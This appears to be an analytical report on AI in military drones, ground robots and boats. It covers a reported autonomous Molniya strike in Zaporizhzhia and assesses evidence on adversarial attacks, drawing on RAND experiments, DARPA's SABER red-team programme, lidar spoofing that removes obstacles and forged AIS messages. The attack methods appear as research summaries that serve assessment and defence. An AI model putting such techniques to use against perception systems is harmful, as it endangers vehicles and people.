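The clearest account of a system that disappointed its users is that of Skydio's X2 reconnaissance drone. Its radio link used fixed frequencies, and Russian jamming cut its communications and shortened its range. CSIS says this damaged Skydio's reputation among Ukrainian forces. Skydio then developed the X10D, which can resist jamming and navigate without satellites, and sent about 1,000 drones to Ukraine. Skydio itself told CSIS about the X2's problems when it had a successor to offer, and manufacturers without a better model ready have much less reason to discuss a failure.

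### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The Russian Molniya drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 crashed into a wall near a petrol station. The victims were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian experts and officials say in the New York Times investigation *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station, where it chose its own target, most likely propane tanks.

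The evidence for this varies in strength. Meduza also reports that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.

| Reported evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antennas or radio signals | No pilot steered the drone by radio | The drone may have followed a programmed route |
| A camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer | The drone could process images on board | It may have used them only to navigate |
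| Terrain images in the computer's memory | The drone could find its way by landmarks | How it chose the final target |
| Code that shows which targets it had learned to attack | The drone could recognise those targets | Whether it recognised one on 6 July |

Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* also says that the antennas alone would not prove that the drone chose its target. The case for autonomous targeting therefore depends mostly on the code, which outside experts would need to examine. Resistance to jamming would be even weaker evidence, because Ukrinform's *Russian forces using hard-to-jam LTE-controlled drones in attacks on Zaporizhzhia* reports that Russia also attacks the city with hard-to-jam drones that a pilot controls over the mobile phone network.

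Only part of the story has been independently confirmed. Nvidia confirmed that the newspaper's photographs show a Jetson Orin, but those photographs are of two other drones. Three days before the strike, in 24 Канал's *Россияне начали массово применять в Запорожье автономные дроны "Молния" с ИИ* (2026), Beskrestnov warned that Russia had begun mass use of autonomous Molniya drones in Zaporizhzhia and that drone detectors don't work against them. This makes the newspaper's account more credible, because he could not have based his warning on wreckage from 6 July. But he too advises the Ukrainian government, and his warning does not show what happened at the petrol station.

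Later accounts are somewhat less cautious. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, told Kramer that this "would be" the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. Rzeczpospolita adds that this depends on the findings being confirmed. But Yeniçağ's *Savaş alanında korkutan milat* says that Ukrainian experts have proved it, and LB.ua's introduction also treats it as established.

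The drone also appears to have missed. It hit a wall instead of the propane tanks, and the published accounts don't explain why. It may have failed to avoid an obstacle, misjudged its position, or misidentified an object. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute told Kramer that the drone had been trained in virtual reality to track specific objects. Differences between simulated and real streets could have caused an error, but that is speculation without a record of what the model detected just before impact.

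According to Yeniçağ, people in Zaporizhzhia have tried to hide petrol-station tanks behind plastic sheets hung at different angles to mislead the drones' cameras. If the report is accurate, this is one of the few reported disguises aimed specifically at an image model, and civilians are using it. The newspaper gives no source and no evidence that the sheets work.

### Why strike videos give no failure rate

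An expert quoted by UNN says AI target selection is used in practically every strike that Ukrainian units show on Russian supplies far from the front. Such videos can be evidence that a drone hit a truck, but they can't show how often drones miss, because armed forces choose which recordings to publish and have good reasons to prefer hits.

Let $h$ be the share of attacks that hit, and let $v_h$ and $v_m$ be the shares of hits and misses that appear in published videos. The share of published videos that show a hit is then

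$$\frac{h\,v_h}{h\,v_h+(1-h)\,v_m}$$

If a hit is 50 times as likely as a miss to appear online, 96% of the published videos of a drone that hits 30% of the time will show hits. For a drone that hits 70% of the time, the figure is 99%. A viewer could hardly tell the two drones apart, and if nobody publishes misses, every published video of either one will show a hit.

Independently confirmed videos cover only some of the reported attacks. In *Rusia y Ucrania tienen otro frente de batalla*, Paton Walsh, Wright and colleagues (2026) located and confirmed at least 30 videos of attacks on petrol stations from June and July. Ukrainian officials counted more than 200 stations hit in those months, or roughly seven stations for every confirmed video. In Zaporizhzhia, the acting mayor counted 54 attacks on petrol stations in the 24 days to 27 July. None of these counts separates drones with onboard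 recognition from those flown by a pilot, and the attacks missing from them can't be estimated without the number of drones launched.

A drone that flies without a link also leaves a gap in the evidence, because it sends no video back. If it explodes, its recording is probably lost, and its operators may learn the result only from another drone or from pictures from the ground. If it fails to explode, the opponent may recover the computer. Wreckage therefore overrepresents drones that failed to explode, while published videos overrepresent successes.

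To calculate a failure rate, researchers would need a record of every launch, including drones that never regained contact. Each entry would have to give the software version, the weather, the state of the radio link, the target's appearance, whether and when a person chose the target, and the outcome. Storing the detector's bounding boxes and confidence scores with the original video would help researchers distinguish a recognition error from a broken motor or a gust of wind.

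Such logs would make the striped trucks fairly easy to study. If a detector missed 25% of plain trucks and 40% of striped ones at the same distances, researchers would need about 150 independent approaches to each kind of truck for an 80% chance of finding that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Several frames from one approach would count as one observation. If the Russians changed the paint before the Ukrainians had made 150 approaches, researchers would have to restart the count for the new pattern.

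## Red-team exercises and evidence on ground and surface vehicles

A red team attacks a system as an opponent would, to find its weaknesses. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that the agency wants such teams for military AI because the results of most attack demonstrations may not carry over to military operations. Those demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and had access to the model.

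An operational red team must find its own way to attack a complete vehicle while the vehicle performs a task. It must obtain the model or attack without it, and deliver the altered input through a real sensor in whatever light and weather there is. Laboratory tests usually count wrong labels, while an operational test records whether the vehicle arrives late or fails its mission. A drone may still follow a truck that its detector misses in a third of the frames, but a ground robot that fails to detect a single ditch may be unable to continue.

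### RAND's assessment from about 2022

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation assessment by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, examines whether an enemy could use such attacks in war. It dates from about 2022 and covers the methods of that time. In its scenario, US forces search for a valuable enemy asset using aerial cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. AI sorts the data, people check its results, and the enemy tries to keep the asset hidden.

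The first experiment measured how much the attacker's knowledge of the network matters. The researchers trained a simple network to sort tiny images into ten categories, which it did with 73% accuracy. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, using substitute networks when the attacker did not have the original.

| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Parameters, design and training data | 8% |
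| Design and training data | 10% |
| Design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Secrecy helped surprisingly little, but the attacker had the advantage of being able to change every pixel. The images were also very uniform, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the substitute model may therefore have closely resembled the original. They still advise armed forces to protect parameters and training data, because an attacker who lacks either needs more time and money.

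Researchers also tested keeping spare models in reserve to replace any that an enemy steals. Splitting the training data among the models makes each one weaker. When the attacker had no inside knowledge, three models each trained on a third of the data were only 10–12% accurate, compared with 18% for one model trained on all of it.

For the camera, the assessment relies on a trial with a Jeep and a drone, which appears to be the Mojave Desert test described earlier. According to the assessment, patches could disturb the detector's boxes up to an altitude of about 30 m, for example by making it report the Jeep as two objects. Above that, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The separate paper's verdict of "entirely ineffective" is more absolute, but both accounts may be fair, because reporting the Jeep as two objects does not hide it.

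Zhang and colleagues conclude that a patch might have to be as large as a football field to work against surveillance aircraft, which they picture flying at 25,000 feet (7.6 km). This conclusion does not apply to small drones at low altitude. With the example camera, a pattern seen from 25,000 feet would have to be about 150 m wide to cover as many pixels as a 1 m pattern seen from 50 m. A surveillance aircraft would carry a longer lens, so the pattern could be smaller.

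They also calculate that, at 30 frames per second, even a patch that works in 99% of frames would let the detector find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. They acknowledge that this assumes independent errors. In real video, the detections would probably come in bursts with longer gaps between them.

The radar experiment shows that a defender can adapt quickly once the method is known. In simulation, small metal reflectors on vehicles lowered a detector's average precision from 57% to 32%, while reflectors placed at random in the scene made no difference. After the researchers retrained the detector on examples with reflectors, its average precision rose to 56%.

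The third experiment concerned voices in intercepted communications, not the modulation of radio signals. A network identified Mandarin speakers correctly 82% of the time. An optimised alteration reduced this to 70%, but ordinary static reduced it to 56% and a lower sampling rate to 32%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that crude methods work better than adversarial ones. However, they tested only a transferred attack, which they had optimised against a speech-to-text model. An alteration optimised against the speaker model might have done much better.

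The assessment's main conclusion is that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, and that cheaper methods often work better. The researchers say this could change. They could not reproduce some published attacks and suspect that those papers reported only their best examples.

Two features of the scenario limit what the assessment shows about small vehicles. People review each detection before anyone acts on it, whereas a drone without a radio link may act alone. The researchers also left out decoys, which are among the most common forms of deception in Ukraine, because they lacked time and resources.

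### From general defences to testing whole vehicles

DARPA's earlier programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), announced in 2019, concentrated on defences. In the announcement, DARPA (2019) cited an altered stop sign that a model had read as a 45 mph speed limit, and said that existing defences protected only against specific attacks defined in advance. GARD was meant to find defences that worked against broad categories of attack.

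The GARD programme's most visible products are tools for researchers. DARPA's *GARD* lists Armory, a platform for repeatable tests of defences; the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox; and APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches in real scenes. The programme was due to end in fiscal year 2024. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), DARPA official Matt Turek says the programme built "state-of-the-art defenses" and passed some of them to the Pentagon's AI office, but he gives no figures for how well they work on a vehicle.

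The successor programme does not cover defence. DARPA's *SABER* describes a plan to build a red team, to serve as a model for others, for autonomous ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years. The stated reason is that adversarial attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", so the risks to military systems remain largely unknown. Bastian, the programme's manager, told SIGNAL Media that industry's red teams were concentrating on language models rather than the older kinds of machine learning built into battlefield systems.

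### SABER's exercises

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the call for proposals, sets out a programme of 24 months.

| Months | Stage | What the red team tries to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Preparation | Develop its first tools |
| 5–13 | Ground vehicles | Reduce their average speed on the way to a goal |
| 14–22 | Drones with rotors | Make reconnaissance or strike missions fail |
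| 23–24 | Write-up | Record methods and lessons |

Each nine-month exercise contains four experiments of about a week each, in months one, three, six and nine. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing methods, which gives a baseline for the others. The team may attack any point that affects the AI, including the surroundings, the sensors, the training data and the model. Taking over a vehicle's steering directly is out of scope, because that would test ordinary computer security.

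According to the call, the team receives no passwords, model parameters or hidden entry points in advance. But DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that the exercises will compare several levels of access, from full knowledge of the model to almost none. That comparison could be the programme's most useful result, since it would repeat RAND's knowledge experiment on real vehicles.

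The drone exercise may also come close to the missing test of jamming combined with an adversarial input. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) shows electronic warfare cutting off the human operator and the red team then manipulating what the drone's sensors receive. The team would still need the four-way comparison described earlier to separate the effects of the jamming and the adversarial input.

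DARPA scores the red team with a single number:

$$R=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C}$$

$P$ is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, $T$ and $C$ are the attack's time and cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights $\theta$ add up to 1. The target is a 40% rise in $R$ over the baseline by the fourth experiment.

The team could reach that target without doing any more harm to the vehicle. If the weights are equal, the attack leaves the vehicle with 80% of its normal speed, and time and cost are both 0.5, the score is 1.67. Cutting time and cost to 0.24, with the vehicle's speed unchanged, raises the score to 2.34, a gain of 40%. Readers could therefore learn little about vulnerability from a published value of $R$ unless DARPA also published $P$. Bastian calls $1/R$ a stand-in for the security risk, but it falls as the red team becomes more effective,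 so the label appears to be backwards.

### Contracts, but no public results

DARPA awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the US software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract. Kitware leads the development of physical attacks and will take part in field tests.

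Both announcements refer to protecting military AI, but the protection is indirect. DARPA told applicants that the programme "is not interested in defense", though the red team will tell the vehicles' developers what it finds.

No results from the exercises had appeared in public by early October 2026. Neither announcement gives a start date for the 24 months. If they began with one of the two awards, the ground exercise would have started between June and September 2026, and the drone exercise would end between late 2027 and early 2028. Many of the results may stay secret even then, since participants need security clearance and DARPA must approve any publication.

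### DARPA's claim and the later evidence

The *FlyTrap* umbrella is the strongest evidence against a broad reading of DARPA's claim, because it deceived commercial drones in flight, though not in a military operation. The striped trucks in Ukraine are used in military operations, but nobody has published a measured effect. DARPA's claim still fits the public record on optimised attacks on military vehicles, though secret tests may already have made it out of date.

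US Marines have defeated a military detector without any optimisation. Paul Scharre (2023), in *Four Battlegrounds*, retells a DARPA official's account of the test. Engineers spent six days training a robot's detection system on Marines who walked around in front of it. On the seventh day, they challenged eight Marines to approach and touch the robot without being detected.

All eight Marines evaded detection. Two somersaulted for 300 m, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up disguised as a fir tree. A human guard would have noticed them at once, but the system had learned to detect people by what they look like when walking. The Marines deliberately created a distribution shift by changing how they looked and moved.

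Eight approaches are too few to establish a general failure rate. If they were independent, a system that detects 31% of such approaches would still have about a 5% chance of missing all eight. The robot was also parked, and its developers could have added somersaults and boxes to the training data afterwards. The story is still a useful warning about red teams made up only of machine-learning specialists, who might have spent the week testing a printed pattern instead of trying such simple tricks.

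### The view from a ground vehicle

A ground robot's camera sits low and looks almost horizontally, so it sees patterns on the ground at a shallow angle. If the example camera is 1.5 m above flat ground, a 1 m pattern lying on the ground 20 m ahead is 19 pixels wide but little more than one pixel high. The same pattern on a wall facing the camera at that distance covers 19 by 19 pixels. Roof and ground patterns designed against drones should therefore have little effect on a ground robot, while signs, walls and the sides of vehicles matter more.

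| | Drone | Ground vehicle | Boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| View | From above or at an angle | Low and nearly level | Low, tilting with the waves |
| Approach | From any direction | Along predictable paths | From many directions |
| Light | Daylight or street lighting | The same, plus its own lamps | Strong reflections from the water |
| Background | Mostly ground | Plants, rocks and buildings at many distances | Moving water and sky |
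| Sensors in SABER's plan | Cameras, perhaps thermal | Cameras, thermal, satellite navigation, lidar and radar | No boats included |

The comparison of drones and ground vehicles largely follows Bastian. A ground vehicle's predictable path lets an attacker place a pattern where the vehicle has to pass and angle it toward the camera, but the vehicle's larger number of sensors helps the defender.

Speed matters differently for ground vehicles because they can't stop at once or fly over an obstacle. At 40 km/h, with a one-second delay and braking at 4 m/s², a vehicle needs about 27 m to stop. At that distance, a 1 m pattern covers 14 by 14 pixels. An attack has to work while the pattern is that small, but if it does, a correct detection a few metres later comes too late for the vehicle to stop before the obstacle. A robot moving at walking pace can stop within 2 m, so it has much more time to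 correct a mistake.

DARPA's RACER programme developed autonomy software for rough terrain, mostly on vehicles larger than the small robots covered in this report. HS Today's *RACER's Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Navigate Third Test* reports more than 55 driverless runs in the Mojave Desert, among rocks, bushes, ditches and trees. The vehicles averaged 16 km/h, with a top speed of about 40 km/h.

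The software has to judge ground that it can't fully see, such as the far side of a hill. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) explains that the software predicts what probably lies ahead and becomes more cautious when something looks wrong. An attacker who only wants to delay the vehicle could exploit this caution. If a vehicle drives nine kilometres at 40 km/h and one doubtful kilometre at 10 km/h, its average speed falls to 31 km/h. The red team in SABER's ground exercise could delay a vehicle this way without hiding anything from it.

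The programme's manager also says developers can now retrain the model for new terrain in a day instead of weeks. This would shorten the time a new disguise works, provided someone notices the disguise and collects pictures of it. In November 2025, soldiers used RACER vehicles for reconnaissance in a mock battle. DARPA does not report that the other side tried to deceive the vehicles' models, so the exercise is evidence of off-road driving ability but not of robustness to attack.

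Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes a demonstration in which four RACER vehicles moved and detected targets autonomously, but a person had to approve any shot. This approval step lets the person reject a false detection, but nobody is asked to check for an object the model misses.

### Lidar and the limits of several sensors

A lidar calculates distance from the time $t$ that its laser pulse takes to return:

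$$d=\frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A pulse that returns 100 nanoseconds later appears to come from 15 m farther away. In lidar spoofing, an attacker sends light that the sensor mistakes for its own reflections. This can create false points or replace genuine ones, so that a real obstacle disappears. Both change the measurement before a neural network receives it.

Until recently, researchers had mostly shown this with stationary or slow targets. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle at High Speed and Long Distance*, attacked a car driving at 60 km/h from as far as 110 m away. They report removing obstacles from its lidar data with a success rate of at least 96%. Some of the sensors could recognise their own pulses, but the researchers got past this feature with partial knowledge of the sensor's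 timing.

This is stronger evidence than most of the camera experiments because the vehicle was moving at a realistic speed, but it comes from a road car on a smooth surface. An attacker would find it harder to stay aimed at a robot that pitches and turns on rough ground, and bushes could block the light. On the other hand, an off-road robot has no lane markings or detailed road map to check its lidar data against. No comparable measurement on a small off-road robot has shown which of these differences matters more.

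A second type of sensor helps only if the software combines the readings well. Zhang and colleagues cite a fatal accident in Arizona in March 2018, when an Uber test car with cameras, radar and lidar hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each change erased her earlier path, so the software failed to predict that she would cross in front of the car.

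The Uber accident did not involve an attack, but it shows that a changing label can do serious harm even when the sensors have detected the object. A later version of Uber's software kept an object's tracked path when its label changed, and investigators reported that this version would have prevented the collision. This kind of fix takes almost no computing time, so it should suit small vehicles too.

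### Boats

The maritime evidence comes largely from one group. *Adversarial AI Testcases for Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Walter, Barrett and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of attacks on real autonomous maritime systems in their working surroundings. Several attacks worked, with effects ranging from slight to severe, but the results differed from those in simpler laboratory conditions. *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, by Walter and colleagues, turns that experience into a checklist for testing a system during design and after it enters service. Using the checklist, the team found weaknesses in a real system, including exposure to poisoned training data and adversarial patches.

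These studies show that the weaknesses exist outside the laboratory. They do not give failure rates that would apply to other boats, cameras or seas, and other teams have not yet repeated the studies on a range of small vessels.

Waves and glare make detection difficult even without an attack. A 5° pitch moves the horizon by about 33 pixels in the example camera's image. A buoy 1 m across is only 4 pixels wide at 100 m, so a single wave can shift it by eight times its width, and another can hide it completely. Low sun on the water produces bright patches that change from frame to frame and can saturate the sensor. The same conditions would also disturb a printed pattern, so it is unclear whether rough water favours the attacker or the defender.

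A boat's lower speed gives its detector more chances to spot an obstacle. At 5 metres per second, a boat takes 20 seconds to cover 100 m and records 600 frames at 30 frames per second. To hide an obstacle for the whole approach, a pattern would have to keep working through many changes of angle and light. However, glare in a fixed direction could last just as long without an attack.

Boats also receive Automatic Identification System (AIS) messages, which many ships broadcast by radio to report their identity, position and course. Drones and ground robots usually lack this information. Standard AIS messages carry no proof of who sent them, so an attacker can report a ship that doesn't exist or a false position for a real one. Unlike satellite-navigation spoofing, this doesn't affect the boat's estimate of its own position. It also doesn't require an error by a neural network, because the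 software may accept the message without verifying it.

A camera can check such a report only at short range. In the example picture, a 10 m vessel is about 1 pixel long at 3 km, so an empty view of the sea does not disprove the report. Radar can check at longer range, but a small boat has limited space and power for it, and waves can hide small vessels from radar. False reports can delay the boat if its software makes it slow down or turn away for every unconfirmed one, but software that ignores them may also ignore a real vessel that the camera can't yet see.
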